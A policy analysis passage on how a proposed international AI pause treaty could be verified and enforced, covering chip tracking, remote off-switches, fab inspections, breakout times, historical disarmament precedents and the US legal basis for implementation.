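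Article VII allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners at facilities that matter to national security. Few armed forces would accept the treaty without this provision, but it would give foreign inspectors the least access to the sites where a government could most easily hide a secret project.

### Existing models can also do forbidden work

The conversion plan assumes that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues based this on the models of August 2025, which did not seem able to advance AI research much on their own. They warned that inspectors would find it much harder to check what a model is being used for than whether someone is training a new one. The assumption is weaker now. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors implied that such use was otherwise normal.

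A data centre that never trains anything could still help someone break the ban on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests running automatic classifiers over all inference at monitored sites, including users' prompts and the models' tool use and output. Inspectors would also review the code used in permitted training runs to check for new methods.

This would be far more intrusive than metering electricity. The prompts include medical questions, legal documents and company secrets, and under the MIRI draft the information the Coalition Technical Body collects goes to Washington and Beijing. AI companies already scan prompts for some kinds of misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how complete this scanning is.

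### Switching off what inspectors cannot verify

If the Coalition Technical Body decides that its methods cannot show what a site is doing, Article VII requires the operator to power the hardware off. Inspectors or approved instruments must then continuously confirm that it stays off. Scher and colleagues do not trust remote monitoring of current chips, so they see permanent on-site inspectors or switching the chips off as the only options for now.

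Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable last resort because, as they correctly point out, someone can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Inspectors can also verify a shutdown easily, since the site draws almost no power and gives off almost no heat, and they do not have to understand any code.

The weak point is the decision to shut a site down, because the United States and China could each veto it for their own data centres. Inspectors also do not control the electricity supply, so they would have to rely on the operator, the local grid company or the host government to cut the power and leave it off.

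### Following each chip

Article V treats AI chips somewhat like nuclear material, which inspectors account for from production to disposal. Every transfer requires 14 days' notice. For each one, the Technical Body can demand records of who held the chips at each stage, and inspectors may watch the move. When chips cross a border, both states agree the route, custody and receipt with the Body.

Owners may destroy broken chips only under supervision and by an approved method, after which the state files a destruction certificate. No one may salvage or resell the parts without express permission, because a repairer might rebuild working chips from them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips cheaply to keep them out of the repair trade. In a cluster of 100,000, chips will fail constantly, and the articles contain no simpler procedure for sending one away for repair,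 so operators would probably keep faulty chips on site and ship them in supervised batches.

Paper records do not prove that the chips are still there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which deals with American export rules, lists two checks that need no new hardware. Inspectors could examine a data centre by video, or they could ask an owner at short notice to return particular chips. The second method is new in export control and relatively invasive, but it is powerful if the inspectors choose the chips at random. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and inspectors ask for *k* of them, the chance that they ask for at least one missing chip is about

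1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 1% of a site's chips are missing and inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of discovering the loss, and the size of the site hardly affects that chance. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. To detect a loss of one chip in a thousand with the same confidence, inspectors would need to ask for about 3,000 chips. Reading serial numbers in the racks gives the same odds with less disruption, as long as no one can fake the numbers.

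Chips can also report where they are. A trusted server sends a coded question, and the chip answers using a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within one millisecond of the question being sent, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer unless someone extracts the key. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

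Washington may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, a bill to stop smuggling to China, would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that the company later announced it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology.

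Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress still had to pass. If the bill becomes law, chipmakers will report to the US government. A treaty body could use the same technology, but China would be very unlikely to accept a register that only the US government could read.

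### Who can switch a chip off from a distance

The tools that Article VII allows include chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely if it cannot verify compliance. The earlier web version of the treaty, in *Article VII* from If Anyone Builds It, mentions controls on the chip but not remote deactivation.

Such a switch has to make the chip need permission to keep running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a command to stop. The chip therefore holds a licence that expires, and if no renewal arrives, it slows down or stops. In the scheme described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the licence contains a budget of operations, and the user has to apply for a new licence when the budget runs out.

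*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential part of its circuitry. Anyone trying to bypass the off-switch would have to defeat many of them. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors. According to Ansari, 10,000 blocks would add less than 1% to the area of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Finding space on the chip would therefore be easier than designing the blocks, persuading Nvidia and its competitors to include them, and convincing rival states that no one kept a copy of the keys.

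Who holds power over the chips depends on the rule for renewing their licences. Under the Council's consensus rule, the United States and China could each protect their own hardware. If a licence needed both governments' signatures, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. The mutual off-switches that Scher and colleagues mention as an option would have the same effect. They would make the treaty much harder to break, but each government would have to trust its rival not to shut down AI that its hospitals, banks and public services had come to depend on.

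This objection already matters in ordinary trade. *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026) describes remote shutdown as a threat to national sovereignty, although there is no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia admitting that it disabled chips in use over an export violation. Ansari considers the politics harder than the engineering because many states would refuse to give one authority such leverage.

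The engineering is not ready either. Ansari's ratings of April 2026 rest on published work and take the more cautious view where sources disagree:

| Control | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection; rough power monitoring; cloud companies' usage records | Usable now |
| Tracking location by software; registers of chips | Near-term, with engineering work but no basic research |
| Counting operations on the chip; off-switches inside the chip | Still needs research and development |
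| Limits built into chips on their links with other chips; training that starts only when several parties sign | Speculative |

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) reached a similar result nine months earlier in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They gave data centre inspections their highest rating and controls inside the chip their lowest. They were less hopeful than Ansari about location tracking, but they were judging tracking through secure hardware, not the simpler software method.

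An older estimate comes from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. As Ansari reports it, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit old chips in one to two years if the authorities were already tracking them. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely on people, cameras and power cables at first, though off-switches might make it cheaper to run in the 2030s.

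### What would happen at the fabs

Under Article VI, inspectors follow new chips from production of the logic chip and its high-bandwidth memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation in a declared data centre, to keep anyone from diverting them. TSMC's advanced packaging lines, which join processor and memory, are an especially good place to count chips, because no other company can yet do this work on a comparable scale.

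Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory and circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors would therefore not have to examine every phone processor made on the same production line. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably runs in only two or three plants. China's supply chain is smaller, but it lies outside TSMC's network and would need separate inspectors.

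If inspectors cannot track a fab's output, the fab must stop making AI chips until the Technical Body accepts its safeguards. The Executive Council may also cap total annual production, at a level that would leave enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth for approved uses. Chipmakers could not compensate by designing much faster chips, because Article VIII also restricts research into those.

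Parties could normally sell each other chips, but any transfer of equipment for making AI chips would need the Council's consensus. China, for example, would have to agree before ASML could deliver an EUV machine to an AI chip fab in Arizona. The rule would be stricter for equipment because a chip lasts only a few years, while a fab's equipment can make chips for much longer.

#### Making something else

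A fab that stopped making AI chips could make other chips instead. Advanced logic lines also make processors for phones and personal computers, and a manufacturer can switch products by changing the masks, the plates that carry a chip's design, and adjusting the process. Memory makers can switch much of a high-bandwidth memory line to ordinary memory for phones and computers, although the machines that stack the chips would be used less.

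The largest cost would probably be lost sales, because AI chips earn far more than most other products made on the same lines. The commentary on Article VI gives no estimate of the loss, which would depend on whether other customers wanted the extra capacity. A fab is so expensive that it has to run close to full capacity to pay for itself, so some lines might close for lack of orders even though they could legally continue.

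The ease of the switch is also a problem for the treaty. Under Article VI, monitoring of a fab ends once the owner has repurposed it to the Technical Body's satisfaction. But an owner who has changed only the masks on a logic line can change them back, and new AI chips would appear after the few months that wafers take to pass through the plant. The Body could insist that the owner also remove equipment, or keep monitoring the plant because Article VI covers facilities "potentially producing" AI chips. Packaging and memory stacking are better places to make a lasting change, since phone processors don't need high-bandwidth memory.

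#### Servicing as a lever

Fabs also depend on the companies that built their machines. ASML's EUV machines are so complex that fabs rely on ASML for specialist maintenance and spare parts. PauseAI notes that makers of high-bandwidth memory use EUV machines too, so the Dutch government has some influence over both main components of an AI chip.

Some American legislators want to use this dependence. According to The Standard, the Match Act, which congressional leaders also agreed to attach to the defence act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the sale and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment for China. SMIC has no EUV machines, but it uses older imported equipment that needs upkeep.

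A ban on servicing would work more slowly than a power cut. It is uncertain how long an advanced fab could run without its suppliers' engineers, and the answer would depend on the stock of spare parts and the skill of local staff. The ban would also disrupt production of phone and car chips made on the same machines. Article VI regulates transfers of equipment but does not mention servicing, so negotiators would have to add a servicing ban if they wanted to use one against a state that broke the rules.

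#### Banning new AI chips altogether

If monitoring or anti-smuggling efforts failed, Scher and colleagues would consider a ban on all new AI chips. Inspectors would then only need to check that fabs had closed or were making other products. Barnett and colleagues call a similar plan the Chip Production Moratorium. They gave verifying that a fab has closed their highest rating for readiness, one step above inspections inside a working fab, because satellites and electricity records can confirm a closure. Rival states could check a closed fab without trusting each other or sharing secrets.

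Barnett and colleagues argued in July 2025 that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without control over existing chips, because the hardware needed for dangerous AI might not exist yet. They cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, and much of that growth has probably happened by now. In November 2025, all three were among the researchers who published the MIRI draft, which rejects a policy limited to new chips because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. The later argument is stronger, given that 20.2 million frontier AI chips already exist. A moratorium would still shrink that stock over time, because worn-out chips would have no replacements.

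### How much time each choice buys

If chips were monitored instead of destroyed, a state could expel the inspectors and break the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP before their governments had time to respond. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, the site with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so it would pass the limit in 2.8 hours.

However, a training run could break the limit without producing a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the size of the leading models of 2025 to leave a margin. The same site would need almost 12 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and about four months for one of 10²⁷. No one knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, so the useful warning time could be from days to many months. More efficient methods would shorten it, and so would several sites working together.

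The treaty's procedures look slow by comparison. A suspected state has six and a half days to answer a complaint, and in that time the site could perform about 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 56 times the limit. Licences on the chips would have to be short to help. Even with a one-day licence, a chip could take part in eight forbidden runs before the licence expired, though a weekly licence would stop a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about halfway.

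The condition of the hardware determines how soon a state could begin such a run. Scher and colleagues supply the last estimate in this table, and the others are rough approximations:

| Condition of the hardware | What the state must do first | Delay before training |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing models on a fast network | Expel the inspectors and load the training software | Hours |
| Powered off | Restore power and test the machines | Days |
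| Running existing models on slow cables | Rewire the site | Weeks |
| Chips destroyed, fabs still working | Make and install new chips | Months |
| Chips and their supply chain dismantled | Rebuild the fabs and their suppliers | A decade or more |

Destroying only the chips would delay a state with a working fab by months at most. Suppose the world kept 20 million AI chips and replaced each after five years. The fabs would have to make four million a year, and at that rate they would produce 100,000 in about nine days. A single state would take longer because it would not control the whole output and would first have to restart production. The breakout time would lengthen to years only if the fabs, their equipment and their suppliers were lost too.

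Scher and colleagues reject destroying the chips for three main reasons. They believe inspectors can track the chips and verify their use, so the extra time gained by destroying them is not clearly worth the loss. Keeping the chips would let people keep the benefits of existing models, which makes the treaty easier for governments to accept. Letting other states own AI chips under supervision also gives them a reason to join, since states outside the treaty would be denied the chips.

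The first reason is the most doubtful. It depends on controls that are partly untested against a determined state, and on other governments reacting within days. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good verification and political will would be enough, but they do not test how fast the parties would act. A treaty designed for states that distrust each other should probably not assume a quick and united response. Destroying the chips does not depend on such a response, although inspectors would still have to find the hidden ones. A state that had concealed 10,000 chips would also gain a larger advantage if everyone else had destroyed theirs.

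The parties could also choose measures between these extremes. They could keep only as many chips running as existing services need, switch off the rest, and fit slow cables at the sites that stay open. They could dismantle the packaging lines for AI chips but let logic fabs make phone processors. Barnett and colleagues suggest hardware that can run models but cannot train them efficiently, though they think this would still take significant effort to implement. Such measures might lengthen the warning time from hours to weeks or months and cost less than destruction.

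Destruction is also hard to reverse. The treaty in the MIRI draft is meant to end once researchers can show that more capable systems are safe, and no one knows whether that will take five years or fifty. If it took five and the fabs had been dismantled, the hardware might not be available for another decade, and governments might refuse to sign for that reason alone. Machines that are switched off or slowed down can be restored to full use, which makes these milder steps easier to accept and also easier to undo.

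## Who did the dismantling and converting under earlier treaties?

Under most earlier disarmament agreements, the state that owned the weapons or plants dismantled them itself while foreigners watched. After a military defeat, outsiders decided what to dismantle and supervised the work, but local workers still did much of it. Syria is the main exception, because other states destroyed most of its chemical weapons after it agreed to give them up. None of these owners lost hardware that earned as much money as AI chips do.

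### Chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, requires its parties to destroy their chemical weapons and the plants that made them. An international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspects the work. The Convention's *Article V*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, covers any plant that a state owns and any plant on territory under its control, so private ownership does not exempt a factory. The state must destroy the plant within ten years at its own expense, and it normally pays for the inspections too. The article contains nothing about compensation for private owners.

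OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* describes a procedure that begins with the state declaring who owns a chemical weapons plant and every company that has run it since 1946. Within 90 days the state must close the plant. Its workers disconnect the production equipment, block the pipes to keep chemicals out, and cut off road and rail access for heavy transport. OPCW inspectors then check the inventory and attach seals that reveal tampering. The state chooses how to destroy the plant, but it must agree the plan with the OPCW's Executive Council, and inspectors watch the work. If the two sides cannot agree on how to verify the destruction, inspectors stay on site and monitor it continuously. A pause treaty could use a similar rule so that a data centre's operator could not use an argument over cameras as a reason to delay.

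The Convention also spreads destruction over three periods, so that no party feels exposed while others still have their plants. States compare plants by production capacity, and the states with the most capacity must reduce it to an agreed level by the end of the eighth year. If the United States and China wanted to switch off chips in stages, they could likewise compare their chips in H100-equivalents. The United States would have to switch off more at first, since it has more of them.

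#### When a state may convert a plant

A state may convert a plant to peaceful use only in "exceptional cases of compelling need", and the conference of all parties decides on each request. The state must destroy all the specialised equipment and remove any building features that an ordinary chemical plant would not have. The converted plant may not handle the chemicals most closely associated with weapons. Inspectors may enter at any time for ten years after the conversion, after which the Executive Council decides how much monitoring should continue. The original deadline for conversions was six years after the Convention entered into force. When Libya joined in 2004 and wanted to make medicines at a former weapons plant, the parties changed the rules to allow later conversions.

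States have used this exception for almost a quarter of their declared production plants. Fourteen states declared 97 plants, and by August 2025 they had destroyed 74 and converted 23, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, counts seven converted plants that remain under OPCW monitoring, and OPCW (2025) reports that inspectors visited two in Libya in 2024. The total is probably now 98, because Syria's foreign minister said in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* that his government added a production plant to its declaration in June 2026.

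The Convention's conversion rules are stricter than the MIRI draft's rule for repurposed fabs, but negotiators could not simply copy them. A converted chemical plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other peaceful plant. This test works for chemical plants because making nerve agents requires equipment that most chemical companies do not have. A fab that switched from AI chips to phone processors would pass the same test without removing any equipment, so a rule for AI would have to name the packaging and memory-stacking equipment that must be removed.

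#### Slow destruction and unused inspections

Destroying the weapons themselves took much longer than the Convention's drafters had planned. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished in July 2023, 26 years after the Convention entered into force. Private contractors did much of the work for the US Army. NACWC says that destroying the agents safely was much harder and more expensive than expected. A pause treaty would avoid most of this difficulty, since chips contain no such agents and an industrial shredder can destroy one in seconds.

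The Convention's record on surprise visits, called challenge inspections, is less encouraging, because OPCW had never received a request for one as of October 2025. Any party can demand a challenge inspection in another, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop it. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, the British government accuses Russia of using a nerve agent on British streets in 2018 and calls Russia the greatest threat to the Convention. Yet even Britain had not requested an inspection there. States may fear retaliation, or may doubt that inspectors would find anything after the host has had time to prepare. This record gives little reason to expect frequent visits under the MIRI draft, where the United States and China must both consent before inspectors set out.

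Sometimes one state is responsible for weapons on another's territory. Japan left large numbers of chemical weapons in China during the Second World War, and it is now destroying them there with China's cooperation. By the end of 2024, it had destroyed 118,620 of roughly 153,700 declared items, according to the OPCW. An American company's data centre in Malaysia would raise a similar question about which government should act, but Malaysia would probably want to keep the data centre, while China wanted the weapons removed.

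### Warships and missiles

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and battlecruisers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Each navy disposed of its own surplus ships by breaking them up or sinking them, and could keep one as a target. It had to make a ship unfit for combat within six months and scrap it within 18. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but the parties notified each other, and scrapping a battleship was hard to fake.

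The treaty let each power save money by converting two ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Japan planned to convert two battlecruisers as well, but an earthquake in 1923 wrecked one of them, so it used a battleship hull instead. Its carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The drafters had considered carriers less dangerous than the ships they were converted from, but within twenty years that was no longer true. A pause treaty that lets data centres run existing models carries a similar risk, since those models may turn out to be good at AI research.

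Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side burned, crushed or blew up its own missiles while inspectors from the other watched. By the deadline in mid-1991, the Americans had eliminated 846 and the Soviets 1,846. Before destroying a missile, each side could remove its nuclear warhead and guidance system, and both sides kept these parts.

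The INF Treaty is also a precedent for placing foreign inspectors at a private company. Soviet inspectors permanently watched the gates of a factory in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors, and American inspectors did the same at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. But they mainly checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and had no general right to walk around the factory. AI chips fit in a car boot, so inspectors at a data centre's gate would have to search almost everything that left.

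The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 divided the work in the same way for long-range weapons. The US Air Force cut up B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for Russian satellites to photograph. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states had trouble paying for their share of the work, so the United States financed much of it and hired contractors to help destroy missiles and silos. This suggests that a pause treaty could subsidise poorer members, though companies such as Microsoft and Alibaba would have a weaker case for help.

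### Iran's centrifuges

Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104. Iranian technicians disconnected the surplus machines and moved them into a hall at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them with seals and cameras. Iran also removed the core of its reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete. In January 2016, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps, and other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

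This case is the most like consolidation in the MIRI draft. Iran kept ownership of thousands of valuable, dual-use machines, stored some of them under seal and ran the rest within agreed limits. It took about 13,000 centrifuges out of service within months, which makes the draft's 120-day deadline look physically feasible for large, known sites. However, Iran had only two enrichment plants, and a single state agency ran both.

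The seals on Iran's stored centrifuges could reveal a violation but not prevent one. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits and bring stored centrifuges back into use. Filling the Arak reactor core with concrete was harder to reverse. Sealing AI chips in a room would have the same weakness as sealing the centrifuges, and an operator could restart the chips sooner.

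### Syria gave up its weapons and others destroyed them

In 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people, Syria agreed to join the Convention under American and Russian pressure. It also wanted to avoid air strikes by the United States and its allies, as L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials* recounts. Syria was in a civil war, had no suitable destruction plant and said it could not pay for one.

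Syrian workers disabled the equipment for making chemical weapons, packed the chemicals and drove them to the port of Latakia. Danish and Norwegian ships took them abroad. An American crew neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material aboard a ship in the Mediterranean, while plants in Britain, Finland, Germany and the United States destroyed most of the rest. A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations oversaw the operation. Other states supplied most of the money and equipment. According to the OPCW, more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals had been destroyed by January 2016.

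The operation succeeded only with what Syria had declared. The OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it documented many further chemical attacks, attributing some to the Syrian armed forces. Inspectors gained much better access after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, but a UN official quoted in the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* said more than 100 others might have been involved. In May 2026 an OPCW team found undeclared weapons. Three months later the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. Syria's ambassador complained that Israeli attacks had at times halted the work completely.

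The MIRI draft's withdrawal clause, which would make a departing state send its chips abroad or disable them, resembles the removal of chemical weapons from Syria. Although Syria was weak and under threat of attack, it kept part of its programme for eleven years, and much of that was discovered only after a change of government. AI chips would be easier to hide than a chemical arsenal because they leave no toxic residue or victims.

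### Iraq and Germany after defeat

After a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council made the elimination of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and their factories a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to do this. Iraq had to hand its chemical and biological weapons over to the commission and destroy its missiles itself under supervision. The IAEA took exclusive control of Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material. Iraq accepted the resolution within days, but it had just lost a war and was under a trade embargo.

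UNSCOM could choose sites that Iraq had not declared and order the destruction of what it found there, but Iraqi workers did much of the manual labour. At Muthanna, the main chemical weapons site, they destroyed nerve and mustard agents under UNSCOM's direction between 1992 and 1994. They also demolished Al Hakam, which Iraq had presented as an animal feed plant until inspectors established that it had made biological weapons. The Security Council held Iraq liable for the costs, and the United Nations later paid them partly from frozen Iraqi assets and oil revenue.

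By the time UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, it had overseen the destruction of most of the weapons it knew about, but it could not account for all of them. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and could not prove afterwards how many. American investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. Iraq had remained under suspicion because inspectors had not witnessed the destruction, which is a good argument for the MIRI draft's rule that owners may destroy chips only under supervision.

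Germany after 1919 is the older case, and more of its industry was privately owned. The Treaty of Versailles let the victors decide which factories could continue to make arms and required the others to close. The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, which had several hundred foreign officers at its peak, checked compliance across the country. German workers carried out the destruction, and the German government had to pay for both that work and the commission.

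The commission oversaw the destruction of millions of rifles and tens of thousands of guns. At Essen, the private steel and arms company Krupp scrapped its gun-making machinery and began making products such as locomotives. But the German army hid weapons and obstructed inspectors. Most inspections stopped for more than a year after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923. Krupp also moved some of its artillery development to Sweden, through a stake in the arms maker Bofors. German shipyards designed submarines through a front company in the Netherlands. The Allies withdrew the commission in January 1927, and Germany rearmed openly from 1935.

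### Who decided and who did the work

| Case | Owner | Physical work | Verification | Who paid | Consent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920–27 | State and private firms | German workers | Allied officers | Germany | Forced by defeat | Most known arms destroyed; hidden arms and work abroad |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five states | Each navy and its contractors | No inspectors; mutual notice | Each state | Yes | Surplus ships scrapped; some converted to carriers |
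| INF, 1988–91 | United States, Soviet Union | Each side | The rival's inspectors | Each side | Yes | All 2,692 declared missiles eliminated |
| START, 1994–2001 | United States and former Soviet states | Each side and contractors | The rival's inspectors and satellites | Each side, with US aid to the former Soviet states | Yes | Limits reached on time |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | State | Iraqi workers and UNSCOM teams | UNSCOM and IAEA | Mainly Iraq | Forced by defeat | Most known weapons destroyed; accounts never closed |
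| Chemical weapons plants, from 1997 | Mainly states | Each state and contractors | OPCW | Mainly each state | Yes | All 97 declared plants destroyed or converted by August 2025 |
| Syria, 2013–16 | State | Syrians packed and moved chemicals; others destroyed most of them | OPCW, at first with the United Nations | Mainly other states | Under threat of air strikes | Declared stock destroyed; undeclared weapons remained |
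| Iran, 2015–16 | State | Iranian technicians | IAEA | Iran for dismantling; IAEA members for monitoring | Yes, for sanctions relief | Completed; partly reversed from 2019 |

In every case where a state agreed willingly, it dismantled the assets it controlled or hired someone to do it. After the defeats of Germany and Iraq, foreign officials took over the decisions, but local workers still broke up many of the weapons, because they knew the sites and the victors did not want to bring in thousands of labourers.

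Syria was an exception to the pattern because it lacked the means to destroy its own stock safely, but the companies that run data centres can unplug, pack and ship a rack better than any inspector could. A foreign team working without their help would need their floor plans and passwords. The precedents therefore support a treaty that leaves the physical work to national governments and the companies, as Article V of the MIRI draft does.

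Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, and "consent" covers very different situations. Iran gave up its centrifuges to escape sanctions, and Syria agreed while American warships were nearby. The list also leaves out the states that refused to disarm. In the cases that failed, Germany and Syria, outsiders could confirm the destruction of what they were shown but could not be sure they had been shown everything. That would also be the main difficulty with undeclared AI chips, whoever did the dismantling.

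### Private hardware that earns money

Most of the assets in these cases belonged to governments, which could give them up without compensating anyone. Most AI chips belong to companies. The MIRI threshold is based on a price of about $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents, and at that price the chips in a site with 100,000 would cost about $3 billion. Scrapping a battleship saved a navy the crew's wages, but a cloud company that switched off such a site would lose the income from it and might still have to repay the loans that financed it.

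The closest precedent for private property is the OPCW's work in the civilian chemical industry. Many ordinary factories make or use chemicals that could also go into weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them continue under inspection. The OPCW carried out 200 of these inspections in 2024. States need national laws to bind companies to the Convention's rules, and the US Congress passed one in 1998. The owners accepted occasional inspections and kept their businesses, much as the MIRI draft would let large data centres stay in private hands.

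The MIRI draft would require far more than occasional visits. The OPCW's 200 industry inspections took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 each. Keeping two resident inspectors at one data centre, as at an American nuclear plant, would take 730 inspector-days a year. All of the OPCW's inspection work in 2024, including its work on weapons, took 3,530 inspector-days, enough for fewer than five data centres.

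AI hardware is also harder to give up than sarin because it has civilian uses. Hospitals, banks and public services already depend on AI models, so governments would want to keep a large share of the chips running, as Iran kept 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium. Keeping those chips would make a treaty easier to sign but also easier to leave. The owners would also press for wider exceptions. States converted nearly a quarter of their chemical weapons plants under a rule meant for exceptional cases, and they would probably find a compelling need far more often for data centres.

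The Krupp case shows how much the government's attitude matters. The company had a commercial reason to preserve its arms business, and parts of the German state helped it and other firms evade the Allied controls. A cloud company that hid chips against its government's wishes would risk a police search, informers among its staff and the loss of its other business. If the government wanted the hidden chips itself, both the owner and the police would work against foreign inspectors.

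## Could the United States government lawfully take over data centres and chips?

Existing law lets the US government demand information about large clusters of AI chips, stop chips from leaving the country and put its own orders ahead of other customers'. No existing power clearly lets it order an American company to switch off its chips in an American data centre, so the government would need a new act of Congress to carry out most of the MIRI draft. Congress almost certainly has the power to pass one. The government would have to pay owners if it took possession of their chips, but it might owe them little if it only restricted what they did with them.

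### Why a treaty needs an act of Congress

A treaty can bind the United States towards other countries without binding anyone inside it. It becomes law that American courts must apply only if its makers intended it to take effect directly or Congress passes implementing legislation. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had found that American authorities broke a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexicans on death row that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to review the convictions, and Texas refused. The Supreme Court sided with Texas because neither the international judgment nor Bush's memorandum was law that a state court had to apply.

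Article V of the MIRI draft places its duties on governments, so a court would very probably rule that Congress had to pass a law to carry it out. Until Congress did so, a private owner of chips or data centres in the United States would not break American law by ignoring the treaty.

Congress has wide powers to implement a treaty. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds that Congress had passed to carry out a treaty with Britain, although lower courts had struck down an earlier bird law with no treaty behind it. The Court was more cautious in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Prosecutors had used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention to charge Carol Anne Bond, who had spread chemicals on things her husband's lover would touch and caused her a minor burn. The Court ruled that the law did not cover such a local crime because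 Congress had not clearly said that it should. It left *Holland* in place, though three justices would have held the law unconstitutional in Bond's case.

A law on AI chips would depend less on the treaty power, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and data centres sell their services across state lines. *Bond* is mainly relevant to how the law is drafted. The 16-chip limit would make a small company's third server a matter of international security, and a judge might doubt that Congress meant to go that far unless the statute plainly set that number.

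The problem would arise again each time the Executive Council changed the treaty's limits. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, as law that American judges could enforce. If the Council lowered the limit from 16 chips to five, the new limit would bind American owners only once Congress adopted it or an agency did so under powers Congress had already granted.

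### The chemical weapons law as a model

A statute for AI chips might contain provisions like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which made the Convention's prohibitions federal crimes and opened private factories to foreign inspectors. The State Department deals with the OPCW. The Commerce Department collects declarations from private companies and accompanies inspectors to the companies' plants, along with an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

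Owners may refuse to let the inspectors in. If they refuse a routine inspection, the government asks a federal magistrate for an administrative warrant, which requires evidence that the visit follows the Convention's procedures but no suspicion of a crime. A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal warrant, for which the government must show probable cause. The MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline for access may be too short if the suspicion rests on Chinese intelligence that Beijing will not let an American magistrate see.

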